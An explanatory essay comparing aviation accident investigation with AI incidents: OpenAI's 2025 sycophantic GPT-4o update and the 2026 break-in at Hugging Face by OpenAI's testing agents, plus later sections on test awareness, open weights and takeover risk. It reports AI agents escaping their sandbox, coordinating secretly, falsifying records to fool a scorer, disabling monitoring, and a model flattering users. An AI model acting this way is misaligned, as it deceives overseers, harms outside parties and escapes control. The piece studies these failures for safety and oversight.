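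Accident investigation, the older part of the system, is also under strain. IATA is concerned about widespread delays in completing investigations, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

### Accidents that nobody can engineer away

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, doubted that learning could ever be enough. He argued that some systems have so many interacting parts that small faults combine in ways nobody can foresee, and are so tightly coupled that each fault spreads before anyone can intervene. He called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because they will happen sooner or later, however careful people are. Adding backups can make matters worse, because they complicate the system and encourage people to take more risks.

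According to Downer, the FAA objected in 1995 that the second slide in the 737's rudder valve, a backup, could fail without anyone noticing and leave the aircraft one fault away from disaster. The NTSB later blamed that slide.

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity makes accidents more likely, but they reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable in whole industries. He placed aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, so by his theory they should crash often, but they rarely do. He also admitted that he might have judged how complex some systems were partly from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. In their view, engineers choose how tightly coupled a system is. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake, and designers can often remove a hazard instead of adding a backup.

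The evidence from aviation favors Leveson and colleagues on the size of the risk. The rate of fatal accidents fell by more than half in the decade after 2015, so if there is a minimum rate, aviation had not reached it by then. Perrow could still be right that the rate will never reach zero. He also came to think that airlines might be a special case. According to Haunschild and Sullivan, he suggested in 1994 that airlines have relatively few serious accidents partly because news of errors spreads so efficiently among them.

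## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the AI model that then ran its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed harmful ideas. Four days later the company began withdrawing it, and on May 2 it published an account of the failure and a list of changes to how it approves updates.

GPT-4o is a language model, a program that writes text in reply to what a user types. Boeing's engineers wrote the rules that determined when MCAS would act, but a language model's behavior comes from training, first on enormous amounts of text and then on scores for its replies. Its developers therefore largely have to try out an update to learn how it behaves.

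Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as single-minded pursuit of human approval. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw it as a problem for the whole industry, with no easy fix. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

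### Five days in April

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. It had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Users soon complained and shared examples of the replies. Fortune reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying. His wording suggests that the problem began before April 24.

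By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the company gives the model before every conversation. This was an interim action, like the crew procedure for the 737 MAX, but users did not have to do anything. On Monday the company began returning everyone to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

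OpenAI could act quickly for much the same reasons as Airbus did when it reversed the A320 software. It had an older version to return to, and anyone who read the replies could easily see the symptoms. It also controlled every copy of the model in ChatGPT, whereas Airbus needed mechanics to work on thousands of aircraft.

The update was live for only a few days, but it reached many people. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, reported 500 million weekly users. If one in 100,000 of them received dangerous encouragement, that would be 5,000 people. OpenAI did not estimate the harm in either of its accounts.

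### A reward signal from the thumbs-up button

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from the second account, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared to a good postmortem of a computer outage.

OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies. The training process scores each one and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. This score, called the reward signal, stands in for what the developers want. OpenAI combines several signals, which reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's guidelines, and whether users like it.

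The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI acknowledged that users can favor agreeable replies. It believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If its share falls to 60 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. Developers can therefore weaken a safeguard without changing it, by adding another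 signal that reduces its share of the total.

The other changes included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but combining them caused the problem.

It is less clear that people generally prefer flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions on subjects such as investing and charitable giving, many of them after talking to a chatbot. Participants rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic than usual 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. OpenAI's explanation may still be right, because the ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic and may have flattered people about as much as they liked. ChatGPT users also choose which replies to rate, so their ratings may not represent everyone's opinion.

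User ratings are not the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it through the stages of training in several model families. Models trained only on the initial body of text already often gave up correct answers when a user disagreed. In every family, emotional validation jumped after training on example replies, before any training on people's preferences. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's explanation that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

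### Why the checks passed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran safety tests, which could block a release. These mostly checked whether a malicious user could do harm with the model and whether it gave bad answers on subjects such as suicide. No test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance but had not yet made their work part of the approval process.

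The company then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model. This was weak evidence, because the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people give higher ratings to flattery, training on ratings produces a more flattering model, and that model will look like an improvement in a trial that counts ratings. Downer found the same weakness in Boeing's fatigue tests.

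OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some felt its behavior was slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against good test results and happy users, and it released the update. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and could have built a test for it. The testers' unease would then have been a reason to look at the results again. Without such a test, their vague unease was weak evidence against favorable data, and a company that stopped whenever testers felt uneasy would release very little.

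### Which requirement was wrong?

OpenAI already had a sound written requirement. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, prohibited sycophancy on both subjective and objective questions, according to Fortune.

The fault lay in how OpenAI trained and approved the model. The new mixture of reward signals reinforced behavior that the Model Spec discouraged, and nobody involved in approval measured whether the model complied with it. The A320's L104 software probably failed at a similar point.

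OpenAI had also classified the hazard as less serious than it was, as Boeing had with MCAS. The company did not treat a bad personality in a model as a reason to block a release.

A test for sycophancy is harder to write than one for the strength of a pressure cabin, which either holds or bursts. Researchers still disagree about which behaviors count as sycophantic, and a supportive reply to a grieving person may be appropriate.

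Most of the changes that OpenAI announced on May 2 concerned approval:

| Weakness in April 2025 | Announced change |
|---|---|
| Problems of personality or honesty did not formally block a release | Treat them as reasons to block it, even without precise measurements and even if user trials look good |
| No approval test measured sycophancy | Add such tests |
| Good figures outweighed testers' unease | Give more weight to hands-on testing |
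| Few users tried the update before release | In some cases, let volunteers try it and comment first |
| OpenAI did not announce the update and gave few details of it | Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations |

In its first account, OpenAI had promised to use training techniques that steer models away from sycophancy and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The second change still trains models for users' approval, but measures it over a longer period. That should help when flattery leads to a bad decision that the user later regrets, but people can also be satisfied for years with an adviser who always agrees with them.

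### Did flattery stay down?

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, the share of sycophantic replies in OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. In OpenAI's early measurements of real use, it fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026.

Outside researchers also found an improvement, though much flattery remained. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used another AI model to play a user with delusions, mania or conspiracy theories. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT and graded the replies over 20 turns. GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behavior per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn. The study covered only 14 conversations for each setup, and the graders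 agreed only moderately, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

The team also tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API and compared the results with another project's from mid-August. In the August results, harmful behaviors were about ten times as common as helpful ones. By early October, helpful behaviors were far more common, although the model's name had not changed. An airline can identify the software in an A320 by its part number, but these researchers could not tell what OpenAI had altered.

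Studies of sycophancy across the industry give different results depending on what they measure. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It found that models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but had become more likely to praise whatever the user prefers. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. Sycophancy also varies by subject. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, found it in 9 percent of the conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison.

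Sycophancy has also not declined steadily over time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent identical messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. The rise was modest, but it shows that a newer model can be more sycophantic than the one it replaces.

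ChatGPT's sudden increase in sycophancy was temporary, but a milder form persists in all the major companies' models. It may do less damage than many researchers expect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning on average, probably because it also gave them useful information. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 percent had predicted the opposite. But the participants were making structured decisions in an experiment, which is a poor guide to how hours with a chatbot affect a person in a mental health crisis.

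### OpenAI investigated itself

No outside investigator examined the cause of the April failure. OpenAI was much more open than AECL had been about the Therac-25, and it admitted that it had overridden its own testers. But outsiders can't check its account of what the reward signals were and how much weight each one had.

Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, has given a different explanation. According to The Decoder, he said ChatGPT's developers deliberately trained it to flatter because users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. Both explanations could be true, since his could account for why GPT-4o was already sycophantic and OpenAI's for why it suddenly became worse. An investigator with access to the training process could have repeated it without the thumbs-up signal and checked whether the model flattered users less. OpenAI reported no such experiment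 and called its explanation an early assessment.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether OpenAI kept its promises. Georgetown Law (2025) noted in November that the company had acknowledged further replies that did not match "desired behavior" and had promised a five-step process for measuring and reducing the harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a later model, has sections on simulated mental health conversations, hallucinations and deception, but no heading in its health and alignment chapters mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it under a broader heading or keep the results private, since it promised in 2025 to run such tests but did not promise to publish them.

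## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and its investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It ran them as agents, with each copy of a model working on a task by itself, running programs and reading the results until it finished or used up its budget. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Without being told to, hundreds of them found ways to cooperate, got onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

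According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of source code. OpenAI had investigated the ChatGPT failure of 2025 on its own, but this time it also let in outside researchers. Their inquiry is probably the closest AI has come to an accident investigation.

### Six weeks of warnings

The agents had done similar things before. During training in May, some of them turned an internal service that supplied them with software into a message board.

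| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The managers who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
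| July 4–7 | Agents overloaded the service, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | Rebuilt the service, closed the known holes and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which cut them off on July 13 | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
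| July 19–21 | Another alert led staff to the agents | Stopped the test, told Hugging Face and then the public |

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these warnings. The restart on July 7 resembles the Comet's return to service before anyone knew why it had crashed, although the holes OpenAI closed were real. The agents still had the same reasons to look for a way out, and they found a new way out within about a day.

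### Three investigators, six days

The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures how dangerous advanced AI models could become, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own.

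They first agreed to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, from June 26 to July 13. This excluded the message boards that agents had built in May and the week after July 13, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own network. Within those dates, the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test contributed. The investigators could not examine anything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.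 An NTSB inquiry with the same limits could have established how a 737's rudder moved and what the pilots did, but not whether the FAA should have approved the valve.

The investigators' main evidence was a copy of the message board, from which they reconstructed more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it supplied a much broader set, covering nearly every agent that had used the board. The investigators estimated that they ended up with a little over 90 percent of the board's activity. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

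Three people could not read all this in six days, since a single transcript often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They handed most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR said it noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident it would have caught any.

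OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the final text, apart from the scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased many others. It also withheld the exact number of agents in the test and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR gave its assurance that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI had cut nothing important to the conclusions. This assurance is useful, but readers cannot check it themselves.

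### What the investigators found

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest were copies of Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it.

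Their motive came from the test, which is called ExploitGym. Each task gave an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and required it to retrieve a hidden code using only that flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

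Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each code. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

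The evidence for this motive is the agents' own reasoning. METR had Sol classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. That interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

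OpenAI put more weight on ordinary cheating. It said a primary cause was that agents looked for solutions online, though it also described their efforts to satisfy the imagined scorer. Guarding the answers better would help if agents were stealing them, but if they were trying to deceive whatever graded them, the same problem could arise in any test or training exercise that has a grader.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. METR looked for such reasoning in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can show that the reasoning was common but not exactly how common.

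In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, an agent had falsified the record to show one command while it ran another. All the examples that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, never a human reader. METR could not rule out subtler cases designed to be harder to find. OpenAI saved its copy of the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough control of its network to alter the board, but METR thought it unlikely that they had done so. Aviation investigators can lose evidence when flight recorders lose data or wreckage burns, but those who investigated the 737 rudder did not have to consider whether the aircraft had deliberately altered the evidence.

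### What a search for causes would need

METR could not explain how the attack ended. At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that morning all eleven agents that had done most to coordinate the attack were gone. METR guesses that some outside process shut them down. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

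Other questions went unanswered because they were outside the investigation's scope: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced this behavior, and whether OpenAI's planned changes would prevent it.

The day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI, METR had published its view of what a full inquiry into an incident like this requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal, and by that standard the July inquiry had only part of what it needed:

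| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Sol only, because OpenAI had locked away the main model |
| Complete records, or the test environments themselves | Most of the records for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behavior | None |
| For the deepest inquiries, retraining a model without part of its data to see what changes | None |

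Such an inquiry could take weeks or months. METR's proposal also concerned more than one company, because its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI looked at training by using AI monitors to review the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and readiness to adopt other agents' goals.

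Training had rewarded some of this. In one exercise, an agent had to re-create a piece of software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a high score. Over one of the training runs that helped produce the main model, agents probed off-limits systems more often. Unauthorized communication stayed about as frequent overall, but the more serious kinds rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of legitimate training in which agents work as a team.

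This explanation is plausible and resembles the company's account of how a reward signal made ChatGPT flatter people. But a trend during training does not prove that training caused the attack, and OpenAI reported no experiment in which it removed those exercises and tested the result. METR's job did not include checking the company's claims, and it did not see the company's report before publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents and that Hugging Face's account was more technical.

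### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the main model, its relatives and their training in July. It also paused the last stage of training for its newest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The lasting changes were these:

- **Isolation.** Code from high-risk tests must run behind two independent layers of network controls, with no route to the internet, even through another internal service.
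- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors must read the agents' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. For the stronger Astra models, the rule covers all use with tools.
- **Stopping.** The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
- **Training.** OpenAI is rewarding models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources.
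- **Responsibility.** New rules will define which behavior staff must escalate, and who can stop a run or allow it to restart.

The 30-minute rule addresses the clearest human error in the sequence, when staff saw the alert on June 27 and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have to justify continuing. The requirement for independent layers follows the principle of fail-safe design.

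Most of the evidence that the changes work comes from OpenAI's own experiments. The company found that models in the same test could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it added the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. It also calculated that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors that review past runs, and if the monitors now in use benefited too, they had an advantage on this incident that they will not have on the next one.

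In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In November it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. California's lawsuit against the company includes both disclosures, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

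### A reporting law that did not apply

Since January 1, 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the governor's emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety tests like the one OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the break-in to the state, though a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

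An aviation rule written this way would have missed the 737 upset near Richmond in 1996, which gave investigators their best new evidence about the rudder. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the California law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not finished. When the break-in became public, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed a model's escape from its confinement. Nobody outside the other companies could tell whether they had better controls or had kept quiet.

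State attorneys general used their general powers instead. A coalition of them demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General. Alabama then issued a subpoena, according to its attorney general's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He argues that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which made it a public nuisance under state law, and that it made deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from these practices. He called the attack one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major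 AI company has found, and pointed to the reports it had published.

### Do lawsuits make companies say less?

OpenAI's reply raises a real difficulty, because Bonta's complaint draws on the company's own disclosures, and a competitor that had published nothing would have given him less to quote. The METR team had similarly worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this concern had influenced their judgment in drafting and editing, but stood by their conclusions.

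Aviation has lawsuits too. Passengers from the JetBlue flight are suing Airbus, but this can't end the official investigation, which is continuing and does not need Airbus's consent. The METR inquiry depended entirely on OpenAI's consent. No law would stop a company from declining the next inquiry if it expected its admissions to be used in a lawsuit.

There are two arguments on the other side. Aviation's protections for people who report mistakes do not cover accidents or crimes, so OpenAI would have had no claim to immunity under them for a break-in at another company. Lawsuits and subpoenas can also uncover information that a voluntary inquiry can't, possibly including material that OpenAI withheld from METR's readers. Bonta contends that the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been open enough.

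So far, legal pressure has not visibly stopped OpenAI from disclosing information. It published its technical report two days after Alabama announced its subpoena, and the October and November disclosures came later. The California case is too recent to show an effect. The risk of silence is greatest for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed. Hugging Face had already announced the July attack and contacted the FBI, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in it.

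### Rogue agents or a badly run test?

Many news reports said the agents had gone "rogue". OpenAI did not use the word in its August summary, but it warned of "dangerous actions that no human directed". State officials attributed the events to the company. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said OpenAI had managed a security test so badly that it let a powerful tool get into other companies' networks. On this view, calling the agents rogue draws attention away from the people who built them, ran the test and ignored the alerts.

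The facts mostly support the officials. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that its customers' models have. It gave agents very large budgets for tasks, some of them impossible, and its training had rewarded similar behavior. Staff had also seen the warning signs. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that models hacking the systems around them had been a focus of that job. If every major developer has this problem, as OpenAI says in its defense, the attack was easier to foresee.

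But calling the agents a tool is also incomplete, because nobody at OpenAI had specified an attack on Hugging Face, whereas MCAS did what its designers had specified. Many of the agents also recognized in writing that the attack was off limits before they joined in. If the failure had been only one of security, the repairs of early July might have been enough. Calling the agents "rogue" does the most harm when it ends the inquiry, as "pilot error" can after a crash. METR's report describes what the agents did and how they reasoned, but for now the public has mainly OpenAI's word on the causes in the company's training and management.

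## Which of aviation's conditions hold for advanced AI

Aviation's revision cycle depended on its institutions and on conditions such as having many aircraft in service and designs that changed slowly. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, meet a few of these conditions better than aircraft do. Hundreds of millions of people use them, and a developer can replace a faulty version within a day. But new designs arrive every few months, models can sometimes tell a test from real use, and no US agency can order every developer to correct a fault that one of them has found. Researchers disagree most about future AI, because a sufficiently capable system might cause a failure that leaves nobody able to respond.

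### Billions of hours with short-lived designs

Released AI models meet the condition of long service experience. Engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours to confirm a rate of one failure per billion hours, and jets have not flown that many. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and if each used it for an hour a week, they would reach 3 billion hours in six weeks. AI developers can therefore observe failures that are far too rare for any aircraft manufacturer to measure.

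This condition does not hold for models that are still in the laboratory. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Hours of conversation also reveal little about how a model behaves when it works alone for days, just as years of safe use of the Therac-20 were little evidence that the Therac-25 was safe.

Design stability does not hold for advanced AI, because a new model comes out of new training and a new ability can bring a new kind of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but this model often kept trying. In one exercise, OpenAI told it to post its results only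 on an internal channel, but the exercise's rules called for a public posting. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted publicly. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this kind of behavior.

OpenAI then went through a small revision cycle. It paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of each one separately. When it replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor and restored limited access.

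OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, one day after an alert led its staff to the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Those agents had also escaped a closed environment, but during a hacking test. The lessons OpenAI learned from one use of its models had not protected another, so the condition of recursive practice holds only partly.

Some lessons carry over from one model to the next. For example, Queen and Zou found that newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers under pressure. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. An airline that replaces a cracked joint can expect the next aircraft of that type to need the same repair, while an AI developer can expect only that the next model may have a related problem.

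### When a model recognizes the test

An aircraft behaves the same whether or not engineers are watching it. De Havilland got misleading results from the Comet's test cabin because earlier strength tests had changed the metal, and British rules later required fatigue tests on a cabin that had not been through such tests. The 3-billion-hour figure holds only if failures are as frequent in testing as in service. If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, more hours of testing cannot correct the resulting error.

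Evidence of this appeared in 2026. Some of the agents in OpenAI's hacking test falsified their records to deceive the scorer they believed was checking them. In July, in a separate test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and reported in October that they attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. The replay alone cannot show how much of that improvement would carry over to real use. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, also reported more signs than before that the model recognized evaluations.

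Still, many failures have been easy to see. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days. OpenAI's long-running model told its user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting around a security check. In the British replay, telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less, so a belief that nothing was at stake cannot fully explain the attacks.

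The condition that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real use partly holds for advanced AI, and it is likely to weaken as models get better at recognizing tests. This makes close monitoring of real use more important for AI than for aircraft. If the monitoring never stops, a model has less opportunity to tell tests from real use.

### What developers can trace to training

AI investigators have one advantage over aviation investigators, which is that a model's written reasoning can show what it was trying to do. The NTSB had to infer the USAir pilots' intentions partly from a grunt on the cockpit recording. METR used the agents' written reasoning to identify their main motive in six days.

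Tracing the behavior back to training is harder. Airbus could compare the faulty L104 software with the previous version and look for the function that lacked protection. A language model has no such function, because its behavior depends on billions of numbers that training adjusted together. A developer can look for correlations, as OpenAI did when it reviewed past training runs after the break-in. To confirm a cause, the developer would have to change the training and see whether the behavior also changes.

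OpenAI came close to doing this with its long-running model. It noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and when it trained the model to remember them, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. This is good evidence that forgetting was one cause, though OpenAI did not give figures and changed the monitoring and other training in the same period.

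OpenAI has published no comparable experiment for ChatGPT's flattery or for the Hugging Face attack, and nobody outside the company can run one. The condition partly holds, because investigators can often establish what a model did and what reasons it gave, but the explanation of how training led to the behavior usually remains the developer's own theory.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Developers can correct an AI model faster than any machine in the five engineering cases, as long as they run every copy. OpenAI returned all ChatGPT users to the old model in about a day. Sam Altman told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model behind the Hugging Face attack, according to remarks collected in *AI #179 Part 2*.

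Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download them, copy them and run the model on their own computers. An airworthiness directive works because every airliner is on some country's register, but there is no register of downloaded models.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of controlling AI models while people use them. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but the ratings assume a cooperative company that runs the model for its customers. Controls in the company's systems don't affect a copy on a private computer, and a user with a copy can remove safeguards inside the model with fine-tuning, a short round of further training. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

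Fast correction therefore holds for hosted models but not downloadable ones. A developer that publishes weights has to find the dangerous faults before release instead of learning about them from service. OpenAI accepts part of this, since it thinks that before publishing a model's weights, developers should consider how a malicious person could modify the model. The same problem would arise if someone stole a hosted model's weights.

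### A failure with no second attempt

Every accident in the five engineering cases left the investigators, the regulator and most of the fleet intact. After the two MAX crashes, engineers corrected all the remaining MAX aircraft. The revision cycle needs failures to be this limited because people must survive them and still control the machines.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argues that this condition will stop holding. People normally solve hard technical problems by trying, failing and trying again. But at some level of ability, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone or take control permanently, and nobody could then correct the mistake. Developers must therefore get the AI's goals right the first time they run a system with that ability, which he calls the first "critical" try. He expects that people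 would solve the problem if they had a century and unlimited attempts.

In his view, practice on weaker systems would not be enough, for two reasons. Developers can only train a model in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, so its good behavior has to carry over to conditions it has never met. Some problems may also appear only once a model is capable enough to be dangerous. For example, a model might behave well because it expects its developers to correct it otherwise, and stop once it could prevent them from doing so. A careful developer could not avoid the danger by waiting, because others would reach the same ability a few years later.

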